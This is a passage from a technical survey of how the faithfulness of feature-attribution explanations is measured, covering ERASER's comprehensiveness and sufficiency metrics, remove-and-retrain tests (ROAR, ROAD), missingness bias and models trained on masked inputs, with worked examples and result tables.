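| BoolQ | 0.010 / 0.022 | 0.024 / 0.031 | 0.028 / −0.154 | 0.000 / 0.005 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
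| CoS-E | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

LIME scores best on both metrics on every dataset except Evidence Inference, where gradients do better. This may be partly because LIME, like RISE, computes its importance scores by hiding parts of the input, much as the metrics do.

Attention does clearly better than the random ranking on Movie Reviews but hardly any better elsewhere. On e-SNLI its sufficiency is 0.583, against 0.487 for random, so keeping only the words with the most attention lowers the probability of the model's original prediction more than keeping randomly chosen words does. Gradients also do slightly worse than random on sufficiency for BoolQ, FEVER and CoS-E.

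The rows for Evidence Inference and BoolQ deserve less weight. Their texts were too long for BERT, the pretrained transformer used for the other five classifiers, so DeYoung and colleagues used an older design that reached F1 scores of only 0.429 and 0.471 on the two tasks. They observe that weak models tend to give poor word rankings that differ little in quality. There may be little to explain in a classifier that has learned little about its task.

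A different method, attention, agrees best with annotators. It has the highest AUPRC on five of the seven datasets, and LIME has the highest on the other two, FEVER and e-SNLI. The contrast is greatest on Evidence Inference, where attention scores 0.506 and the other three rankings score 0.014 to 0.016. Attention there highlights the passages a doctor would point to, but removing the highlighted words barely changes the model's confidence.

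This is a good reason to keep the two kinds of score separate, but some researchers combine them. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) adds token F1, IOU F1 and comprehensiveness and subtracts sufficiency to get one overall score. A similar sum for Evidence Inference, with AUPRC in place of the two F1 scores, is 0.53 for attention and 0.20 for gradients, even though gradients do better on both faithfulness metrics.

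### When either word is enough and when both are needed

Two small cases show why ERASER needs both metrics. In the first, a review contains "superb" and "masterpiece", and the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 if at least one of these words is present and 0.5 if neither is. A rationale that contains only "superb" has a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, because "masterpiece" is still in the text after "superb" is removed, and a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, because "superb" alone keeps the probability at 0.9.

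In the second case, the model has to detect that "the man is asleep" contradicts "the man is awake". It gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.9 if both "asleep" and "awake" are present and 0.5 otherwise. A rationale containing only "asleep" therefore scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

The table adds a third model for comparison, in which each word contributes 0.2 independently. Each cell again gives comprehensiveness and then sufficiency.

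| Rationale | Either word is enough | Both words are needed | Each word adds 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two words | 0 / 0 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.2 / 0.2 |
| Both words | 0.4 / 0 | 0.4 / 0 | 0.4 / 0 |
| Two irrelevant words | 0 / 0.4 | 0 / 0.4 | 0 / 0.4 |

When either of two words is enough for the prediction, a rationale containing only one of them has a comprehensiveness score of 0, the same as a rationale of irrelevant words. Its sufficiency score is better than that of irrelevant words, but no different from that of a rationale containing both words. When the prediction needs both words, a rationale containing only one gets the full comprehensiveness score, while its sufficiency score is no better than that of irrelevant words.

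Redundancy of the first kind is common in real text. *Double Trouble* (2021) includes the film review "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age." The classifier still labels the review positive with a confidence of 1.0 no matter which single word is removed, so every one-word rationale has zero comprehensiveness. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) concludes that a single importance score per word is ambiguous, because it may mean that the model needs the word or that the word alone is enough for the prediction, and proposes giving each word two scores.

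The sum of the two metrics shows which kind of case applies. For an additive model, the sum is s(x) − s(empty) for every rationale, which is 0.4 in the example. A rationale of irrelevant words also gives 0.4 in all three cases. But a rationale with one of the two relevant words gives 0 if either word is enough and 0.8 if both are needed. The same arithmetic works for the AOPC versions, and ERASER's results fit the pattern. On Movie Reviews, the sum is 0.39 for the random ranking and 0.28 for LIME, which suggests that the verdict appears in several places in a review. On e-SNLI, the sum is 0.57 for random and 0.83 for LIME, as expected if the model has to compare words from two sentences.

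### What each metric misses

A rationale containing the full text always has a sufficiency of 0, which is why Yu and colleagues also required rationales to be compact. It also does well on comprehensiveness, since removing everything usually destroys the prediction. Adding a word that the model completely ignores to a rationale changes neither score. The metrics are therefore informative only when something else limits the rationale's length, and comparing rationales of different lengths tends to favour the longer one.

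Both metrics also fail on predictions that a model makes by default. For example, a moderation filter might label a comment "acceptable" unless it finds an insult. Every excerpt from an acceptable comment is then acceptable, and so is an empty comment. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if removing parts of an input can never take it out of its class, even an empty explanation counts as sufficient. Comprehensiveness doesn't help with such a class, because removing any rationale also leaves the prediction unchanged.

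Sufficiency is also a weaker claim than its name suggests, because it only means that the model gives the same answer when it sees the excerpt *alone*. Someone told that a review is positive because it contains "great" may expect the model to call other reviews containing "great" positive, but a review that says "not great" contains the word too. Weinbauer and colleagues study a stronger sense of sufficiency, in which every input containing the explanation must get the same label. They searched ten datasets of molecules, proteins and text for inputs that are contained in another input with a different label, and found some in nine of the datasets. No part of such an input can be a sufficient explanation in the strong sense, because even the whole input is not sufficient in that sense. In the sentiment dataset SST-2, 21% of the entries are like this, partly because the dataset includes many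 fragments of its own sentences.

DeYoung and colleagues wrote that how best to measure faithfulness "is an open question" and offered their metrics as a starting point. They described their leaderboard as a "results board" that favours no single metric, and they published the test data partly because they considered the choice of metrics unsettled.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have since become widely used, including on large language models. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) applied them to five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and eight datasets, partly because an earlier comparison of six metrics had favoured these two. They tested whether explanations stay faithful when engineers remove attention layers to make a model more efficient. They explained each prediction with LIME and with Kernel SHAP, a SHAP approximation,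 and averaged the scores over the top 10% to 50% of tokens.

Removing one attention layer from Llama-3 left its accuracy on BoolQ at 0.82, but LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.384 to 0.088 and its sufficiency worsened from 0.127 to 0.349. With four layers removed, both scores were close to their original values again. It seems unlikely that the model's reasons changed so much and then changed back, but whether the model, its confidence or LIME was responsible cannot be determined from these two scores alone.

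Tropeano and colleagues point out that both metrics tend to fall when a model becomes less confident. Lower sufficiency is better, so a fall in sufficiency looks like an improvement. When they removed 16 layers from Mistral, its accuracy on BoolQ dropped from 0.836 to 0.501, no better than guessing between yes and no. LIME's sufficiency fell from 0.145 to 0.053, and its comprehensiveness fell from 0.344 to −0.003. Anyone who looked only at sufficiency would have concluded that the broken model's explanations were more faithful.

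Generated text has no fixed set of classes, so researchers need to measure something other than class probability. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) holds the model's response fixed and measures how the response's log-probability changes after replacing either the top-ranked prompt tokens or all the other prompt tokens. The paper compares six attribution methods on six small models, using only seven prompts, and reports that its own method did best or close to best in most cases. A log-probability has no lower limit and usually falls as the response gets longer, so these scores are not on the same scale as ERASER's, and their scale differs between responses.

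Commercial models often don't reveal probabilities. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) has the model write a new text from the selected sentences alone, or from everything else, and uses a second model to check whether the new text still implies the original statement. However, a language model may be able to give the answer without the deleted text. If the prompt is a biography of a well-known person, the model may still name her birthplace after the sentence containing it is deleted. That sentence can then look unnecessary even if the model relied on it when it was there.

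Definitions have also changed between papers, so a reader has to check whether a high or low score is good. Sun counts changed predictions and ignores the size of the drop, so in a two-class task a fall in probability from 0.94 to 0.55 counts as no change. Under this definition, *high* sufficiency is good. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses the probability of the correct label instead of the predicted one, which gives a different score whenever the model is wrong. The software toolkit *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) uses "soft" versions that partly blank out words instead of deleting them.

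Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, tested explanations of a classifier that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. They rescaled both metrics so that higher is better. One method, MaRC, scored 0.61 on sufficiency and 0.78 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random scores. Another, ISR, scored 0.62 on comprehensiveness but only 0.28 on sufficiency, because it picks the rationale whose removal changes the prediction most, while MaRC searches for words that are both sufficient and comprehensive. Namazov and colleagues warn against relying on either metric alone.

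A legal expert then read the rationales for ten cases. In seven, the expert judged that MaRC's rationales neither supported the finding of a violation nor were enough to reach it. The expert judged the same of ISR's rationales in nine. Many excerpts were broken phrases, stray dates or strings of case numbers. The classifier, which had an F1 of 0.77, may well depend on such fragments. If so, the rationales could still be faithful, like the header words that LIME found in the newsgroup posts.

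## Retraining the model after removal: ROAR and ROAD

Computing deletion curves and comprehensiveness often involves running a trained model on out-of-distribution inputs, such as photographs with most of their pixels painted grey. If the output falls, it may be because important evidence was removed, or only because the input is unlike the training data.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among a thousand classes. New networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore held enough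 information to classify most of the photographs, so a lack of information cannot explain the drop to 0.5%.

This is a problem for deletion tests. In the same experiments, removing inputs in the order given by gradients, integrated gradients or a random ranking lowered accuracy steeply when the network was not retrained. Anyone looking at those curves would have thought the attribution methods were working.

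### How ROAR works

Hooker and colleagues propose retraining as the remedy, in a test they call ROAR (Remove And Retrain):

1. Train a classifier and compute the attributions for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked t% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier with the same architecture, starting from random weights, on the altered training images.
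4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat the training five times and average the results, then do the same for other values of t (they used 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90).

Lower accuracy is better because it means the removed pixels held information that the rest of the image did not. Two controls do not use the model: a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which marks the edges in an image.

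Hooker and colleagues ran ROAR for 18 attribution methods and variants on the ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes) datasets. They also ran the reverse test, keep and retrain, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and removes the rest. The two tests required 540 altered datasets and five training runs on each, or 2,700 runs in total.

They first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, generated as

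x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with y = 1 if z > 0 and y = 0 otherwise.

Here z, η and ε are random, while a and d are fixed lists of 16 numbers. Only the first four entries of a are non-zero, so z, which determines the label, affects only four features. The noise η affects all 16. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were a good one. When they retrained the model, accuracy did not change until they had removed all 12, or 75% of the features.

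They count this as a success for ROAR, but the formula allows a different interpretation. The noise is about ten times as strong as the signal, so a good linear model estimates η from the 12 uninformative features and subtracts it from the other four. The original model therefore uses those 12 features, and its accuracy falls without them because it can no longer subtract the noise correctly. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone, since each contains signal and noise in a different proportion. ROAR correctly shows that the 12 features contain no information about the label, but it doesn't show that the original model depended on them.

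### Most methods did worse than random

The table gives the percentage accuracy after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed. Guided backprop computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. The methods in the last two rows combine the gradients from 15 slightly noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance.

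| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65 | 84.54 | 76.68 |
| Random ranking | 38.12 | 68.37 | 63.53 |
| Sobel edge filter | 44.33 | 69.58 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 | 66.75 |
| Guided backprop | 59.76 | 75.69 | 70.38 |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 | 68.20 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 8.34 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 | 10.41 |

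Gradients, guided backprop and integrated gradients all do worse than the random ranking. Hooker and colleagues report that this holds at every level of removal, but in their figures guided backprop does slightly better than random when only 10% of the pixels are removed.

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are far better than random. Ordinary SmoothGrad averages noisy gradients without squaring them, and on Birdsnap it left accuracy at 65.02%, almost as high as with the full images. Squaring the gradients before averaging them lowered accuracy to 12.40%. Squaring without averaging made the basic methods only slightly better than random. Hooker and colleagues left open why the two successful methods work, but noticed that they tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

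### The retrained model is a different model

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) used ROAR to evaluate their own attribution method in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. However, they pointed out that retraining can make a model rely on parts of the input it had previously ignored, in which case the test no longer explains the original model.

For example, the newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues explained with LIME relied on header words such as "Posting". If an experimenter deletes those words from every post and retrains, the new classifier can learn from "God" and "belief" instead, and its accuracy may hardly change. ROAR would then give a poor score to an explanation that was right about the original classifier.

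Hooker and colleagues anticipated the objection and replied that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy does not drop, they say, either those inputs were not useful to the original model or other inputs contain the same information. I find the first half of this reply plausible, at least when the drop is compared with a suitable control, but in the second half they concede the newsgroup case.

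ROAR is therefore a lopsided test. A large drop counts in favour of an explanation, while the lack of one says little against it.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, trace some of the poor results to this gap between what a model has learned and what the data contain. They emphasise the sign of the attributions, because ROAR removes the pixels with the highest positive scores first and leaves those with large negative scores, which are often informative. In a handwritten 7, for example, the pixels that count against "7" may form a 1, and a retrained network can learn to recognise sevens from such pixels.

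Cai and colleagues repeated the test on handwritten digits with 90% of the pixels removed. When they removed pixels in the order given by integrated gradients, the retrained network reached 97.02% accuracy, compared with 78.62% for random removal, so the explanation looked worse than chance. When they instead kept the top 10% of pixels, accuracy was 98.99%, compared with the same 78.62%, and the explanation looked excellent. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad avoid this problem because their scores are never negative. But this can explain only part of their advantage, since squaring alone helped so little in the earlier experiments.

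Their preferred test keeps the top-ranked pixels, freezes the hidden layers and retrains only the final classification layer, using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining and keeps the model closer to the original, which is the one that needs explaining. However, part of their case for the test is that it ranks integrated gradients first, as they expected from theory, and that argument is circular if the test is being used to find out whether integrated gradients should rank first.

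### Redundant features

Redundancy is a particular problem in text. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If an explanation correctly marks "great" as important and the experimenter masks that word, a retrained model can still get the sentiment from "liked".

Their solution, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the attributions after each round. The experimenter masks the top 10% of tokens, retrains the model, computes attributions for the new model, then masks another 10%, leaving the earlier masks in place. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should pick out "liked", which is masked in the next round. Hooker and colleagues had suggested recomputing for simple rule-based models, but considered it unnecessary for deep networks and thought it would take too much compute at their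 scale.

Madsen and colleagues tried ordinary and recursive ROAR on the 16-feature data, using the linear model's weights as the explanation. These weights are the model, so a more faithful explanation is hard to imagine. But ordinary ROAR scored them worse than a ranking that puts the four informative features first. Recursive ROAR gave both the same score.

Madsen and colleagues compute a score by dividing the area between the random curve and the explanation's curve by the area between the random curve and the accuracy with everything masked. A score of 0 means the explanation did no better than random, and a negative score means it did worse. They tested four importance measures on eight datasets with two models, an older recurrent network and the transformer RoBERTa. On long health records labelled for diabetes, gradients did not beat random removal under ordinary ROAR, but scored 57%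 on the recurrent network and 58% on RoBERTa under the recursive version. Results also depended heavily on the model. On sentence pairs from SNLI, integrated gradients scored 57% on RoBERTa and −14% on the recurrent network.

The recursion deals with redundancy, but from the second round on, the attributions explain retrained models rather than the model that made the original prediction. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the test can evaluate a method for an architecture but not for one specific trained model.

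### When the mask gives away the class

Retraining also introduces a new source of error, because a network trained on altered images can learn from *where* the pixels are missing. Srinivas and Fleuret mentioned this in passing. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that some methods that learn to select features can encode the prediction in which features they select.

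Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed how the removed area itself can distort ROAR's scores. Suppose a classifier must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation highlights the object, so the experimenter paints over it. The retrained network can then classify the image from the position of the painted area, so accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the good explanation a bad score.

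They analyse this with mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Let C be the class, M the mask showing which pixels went, and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side is the class information in the altered image, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the altered image beyond what the mask provides, and this is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The third is the class information the mask would add beyond what the altered image provides. If every removed pixel has the same fixed colour, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all the class information in the mask.

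In the left-or-right example with equally common classes, the mask provides one bit of information about the class, the remaining background adds none, and the third term is zero. The altered image therefore still contains enough information to identify the class, even though the object is gone.

The effect is large on real photographs. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using only the masks and no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one method, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

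Text has a similar problem. Madsen and colleagues imagine that "and" is slightly more common in positive reviews, so an explanation marks it as important in those reviews but not in negative ones. After the experimenter masks "and" in the positive reviews, any review that still contains it must be negative.

Leakage raises accuracy, which makes a method look worse when the top-ranked pixels are removed and better when they are kept. It could therefore have contributed to the excellent score that integrated gradients received when Cai and colleagues kept the top 10% of pixels. It would also explain a contradiction that Rong and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients ranked worst of four methods when they removed the most important pixels first, but best when they removed the least important pixels first.

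### ROAD: hiding the mask and skipping the retraining

Rong and colleagues make the mask hard to detect by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, their averages depend on each other, so the method solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise filled-in pixels by their exact averages.

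With this replacement, the ranking of attribution methods depends much less on whether the most or least important pixels are removed first. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods both ways. The rank correlation between the two results was −0.01, or essentially no agreement, with a fixed colour and retraining, and 0.61 with the new replacement.

The filled-in images are also closer to ordinary photographs, which reduces the problem that retraining was meant to solve. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 for one removal order and from 0.09 to 0.94 for the other. Rong and colleagues concluded that retraining was unnecessary and named the test without it ROAD (Remove and Debias). Evaluating integrated gradients took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

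ROAD suits fewer kinds of data, because averaging neighbours makes sense for pixels but not for words or table columns. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes it as applicable only to images. ROAD's rankings are more consistent, but two versions of a test can agree because they share the same bias.

### Blurry heat maps score better

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found such a bias. Their argument starts from the data-processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Let A be a heat map, X the image and Z the model and attribution method that produced the map. If k is an operation that uses only the map, such as blurring, then

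I(Z; k(A) | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X).

Blurring a heat map therefore cannot add information about the model, so a better ROAR score after blurring is not evidence that the map has become more informative.

A small example proves that a score can improve even when all the information about the model is lost. The input is two fair coin flips, X₁ and X₂, and the label is X₁. Z is the index of the coin that the explanation ranks as more important, and it is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The attributions are (2, 1) if Z = 1 and (1, 2) if Z = 2. ROAR removes the higher-ranked coin.

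If Z = 1, ROAR removes X₁ and a retrained model can only guess. If Z = 2, ROAR removes X₂ and a retrained model can read the label from X₁ with perfect accuracy. Suppose we replace both attributions with their sum and subtract a tiny amount from the second. The attributions are then (3, 3 − ε) for either value of Z, so they contain no information about the model. But ROAR now always removes X₁, and retrained accuracy is always 50%, the best possible score.

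In the case Z = 2, a badly trained model might rely on the useless second coin. An explanation that correctly names X₂ would then get the worst possible score, and the processed version, which is wrong about this model, would get the best.

Song and colleagues then tested two simple operations on real heat maps: a Gaussian blur and max-pooling, which gives each pixel the highest score in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. They used three image datasets, nine kinds of heat map (including controls) and three levels of removal, which gave 81 comparisons. The table shows how often each operation lowered accuracy and so improved the score.

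| Test | Max-pooling | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

Many individual differences were small, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, were inconclusive. These counts also don't prove that the scores are wrong. Gradient maps are noisy, and blurring can make a noisy map more accurate without adding information, just as averaging repeated measurements does.

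Their comparison of two random controls is harder to explain away. One removes random pixels, as in ROAR's usual baseline, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. Neither uses the model. The table gives the accuracy after retraining on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs.

| Share removed | Random pixels | Random block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7556 | 0.6586 |
| 30% | 0.7269 | 0.4384 |
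| 50% | 0.7099 | 0.2815 |
| 70% | 0.6772 | 0.1705 |
| 90% | 0.6195 | 0.0533 |

A network can infer scattered missing pixels from the pixels around them, but a large missing block may hide the whole object. ROAR therefore gives better scores to heat maps whose top-ranked pixels are clumped together, regardless of which pixels the model used. Song and colleagues found that, across unprocessed heat maps, a measure of blurriness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

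This makes the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad less convincing, and it weakens the reply that a large drop in accuracy shows that the removed pixels mattered to the original model. Both methods tended to remove whole objects, while Hooker and colleagues' baseline removed scattered random pixels. The original experiments did not test removing random blocks, so it is unclear how much of the methods' lead would remain against that baseline. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the blurriness of heat maps alongside their scores, but their evidence covers only images.

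### What the data contain or what the model used

ROAR does not use the original model after the experimenter has altered the images. The final accuracy depends on what a new network can learn from the altered dataset. ROAR therefore tests how much information about the label remains in the data after the features are removed. This is the right test for a hospital deciding which measurements it can stop collecting, because it can train a new model on the remaining ones.

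A creditor who has to explain a refusal needs to know which features the original model relied on, and accuracy after retraining does not measure this. Suppose the lending model relies on an applicant's postcode, but income and employment history together predict default just as well. Removing the postcode and retraining would barely change accuracy, even though the postcode was the reason for the refusal.

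Sarpong and Commey call ROAR "one of the more defensible faithfulness criteria" because it controls for the change in the distribution of inputs. But it does so by replacing the model being explained with a retrained one. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) instead trains a model once with random masks before explaining it, so the model tested is also the one that made the prediction.

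## Preparing the model for missing features

Researchers can train the model on inputs with random gaps before explaining it, instead of retraining it after the removal, as in ROAR. A review with a mask token then resembles many of the training inputs, so the same model can be both explained and tested.

### Why outputs on unfamiliar inputs mislead

Hooker and colleagues retrained the model because a drop in output could come from lost evidence or merely from an unfamiliar input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this reasoning incomplete. They argue that for one fixed model, replacing the features clearly caused the output to change, and that a model used to such inputs would be a different model.

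Hase and colleagues base their own argument on what people take an explanation to mean. Someone told that "superb" was important assumes that the model learned from its training data to treat the word as evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg had called an explanation socially misaligned if it conveys a different kind of information than people expect, and Hase and colleagues apply the term here.

They imagine a BERT model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, so each word's importance is its score minus the mask token's score. The mask token never occurs in the training data, so the data do not determine its score, which depends instead on the random starting weights, the order of the training examples and the designer's settings. If one training run gives the mask token a positive probability of 0.3 and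 another gives it 0.8, a word that scores 0.95 in both has an importance of 0.65 in the first and 0.15 in the second. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the same kind of subtraction, so they have the same problem.

This is a good argument if the reader wants to know what the model has learned. But a developer who wants to know how a particular network will behave when data are missing may also care about the incidental effects of its training.

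### Training on random masks

The remedy that Hase and colleagues propose adds a second copy of every text to each training batch. The copy keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and has the original label. That label may look wrong if the missing words decided it. But over many examples, the model sees which labels go with the words that are left, and learns to make the best guess from them. With enough training on random masks, the output for a text without the words in S should approach

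s(x∖S) ≈ P(class | the words outside S).

The drop s(x) − s(x∖S) then shows how much the removed words added to the evidence for the class.

When Hase and colleagues randomly removed up to 80% of the tokens from SNLI sentence pairs, the extra training reduced the resulting accuracy loss by as much as 22.9 points. On complete texts, it lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, with results ranging from a negligible gain on FEVER to a loss of 1.5 points on Evidence Inference.

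Comprehensiveness scores also fell. The table gives them in percentage points for LIME and for a random search, which tries up to 1,000 random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score.

| Dataset | LIME, ordinary model | LIME, prepared model | Random search, ordinary model | Random search, prepared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 | 75.3 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 36.3 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
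| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 34.0 | 42.8 | 26.5 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 22.1 | 32.5 | 18.8 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 28.6 | 35.3 | 22.2 |
| SST-2 | 52.4 | 45.8 | 56.1 | 49.0 |

Hase and colleagues attribute the ordinary models' higher scores to unfamiliar inputs, which make it easier to find a removal that sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1. They warn against preferring ordinary models just because they seem easier to explain. Unfamiliar inputs are probably part of the reason for the higher scores, but the prepared models were also trained to predict from whatever words remain, so they may depend less on any particular words. The scores don't distinguish between these two causes.

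### Missingness bias in image classifiers

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, use the term missingness bias for errors that a model makes because of how the experimenter removed part of the input. They blacked out 16 × 16 pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and gave the results to a ResNet-50, a convolutional network. When they covered parts of a flatworm photograph, the network predicted a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which parts they covered. Over many photographs with half the patches blacked out, its predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares.

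They compared the ResNet with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and treats each patch as a token. A transformer does not need a complete grid, so the experimenter can leave tokens out without replacing them. The transformer's predictions stayed spread over the classes, and when a prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. The ResNet's predictions were mostly unrelated to the image by the time a quarter of it was black.

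This affects LIME twice, because LIME hides parts of the image to compute its scores and the test then hides parts of the image again. Jain and colleagues tested four explanations of the ResNet's predictions: LIME's explanations of the ResNet itself, of an identical network trained from a different random seed, and of the transformer, plus a random explanation. Blacking out the top-ranked patches changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate for all four, so a researcher might have concluded that LIME was worthless.

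They then retrained the ResNet on images with a random half of the patches removed. After retraining, the explanation of the network itself did best, and all four explanations could be told apart. The test had therefore failed at least partly because the network had not been trained on images with missing patches. The transformer gave clear differences without retraining, so for some architectures, leaving out tokens may be enough preparation.

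### Calibrating a frozen model

Retraining a large network is expensive, and Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, argue that it is often unnecessary. Their method, MCal, leaves the model alone and corrects its logits. If z is the list of logits for m classes, the corrected list is

R(z) = Wz + b,

where W is an m × m matrix and b is a list of m numbers. They fit W and b on pairs of complete and masked inputs, so that the corrected output for the masked input matches the class the model predicted for the complete one. The fitting problem is convex, meaning that it has no local minima to get stuck in, and each fit in their tests took at most five seconds. The bias grows with the share of the input that is missing, so they recommend fitting a separate correction for each level of masking.

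This can help a removal test. Suppose a model gives a brain scan logits of 1.5 for "tumour" and 0 for "healthy", which makes the tumour probability 0.82. Masking half of any scan raises the "healthy" logit by 2, whichever half is masked. If the masked half contains nothing relevant, the probability still falls to 0.38. If it contains the tumour, the "tumour" logit also drops to −0.5, and the probability falls to 0.08. Subtracting 2 from the "healthy" logit changes these two results to 0.82 and 0.38, so that only masking the tumour lowers the probability.

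Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and tables. They measured missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on complete and on masked inputs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the frequencies are the same. MCal often left less bias than retraining the model, although retraining did best on brain scans, where it left a divergence of 0.0007. On the MedQA exam questions, retraining left a divergence of 0.17. When they used one correction for all levels of masking, MCal usually did worse than retraining. It did not reduce accuracy on complete inputs.

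The divergence is a lenient measure because it depends only on class totals. If masking changed the predictions for ten tumour scans to "healthy" and for ten healthy scans to "tumour", the divergence would still be 0.

On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP explanations also had better sufficiency scores after calibration. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because MCal trains the outputs on partial inputs to match the prediction on the full input, which is almost what sufficiency measures. The correction could therefore improve the sufficiency of any rationale, including a random one. It also cannot restore information lost from the logits, so two masked scans with the same logits get the same corrected output, whatever was missing from each.

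### Checking that masked inputs have become familiar

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* fine-tunes RoBERTa to handle masked inputs. Masked language models learn to fill in masked words during pretraining, but with only about 12% or 15% of the words masked, and they may forget the mask token during ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers therefore left half of each batch intact and masked words in the other half, drawing a separate masking rate between 0% and 100% for each text.

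Across 16 datasets, they found no loss of accuracy on complete texts. However, training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and some runs of the larger model failed to converge on two synthetic question-answering tasks, in the worst case three out of five.

A fully masked text shows only its length, so a model should do about as well on it as it would by always guessing the most common class. The models prepared for missing features did, while the ordinary models did worse.

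Partly masked texts have no such point of comparison, so the researchers used a statistical test called MaSF. It records the model's internal activations on randomly masked validation texts. For each new masked text, it then measures how extreme every activation is compared with the recorded ones and combines the results into a single p-value. A value below 0.05 marks the text as unfamiliar. The researchers tested texts masked according to each explanation method, because those are the texts the metric uses. Only the prepared models passed consistently. The researchers acknowledge that passing does not prove a text is familiar, because familiarity is the null hypothesis and a pass only means that the test failed to reject it.

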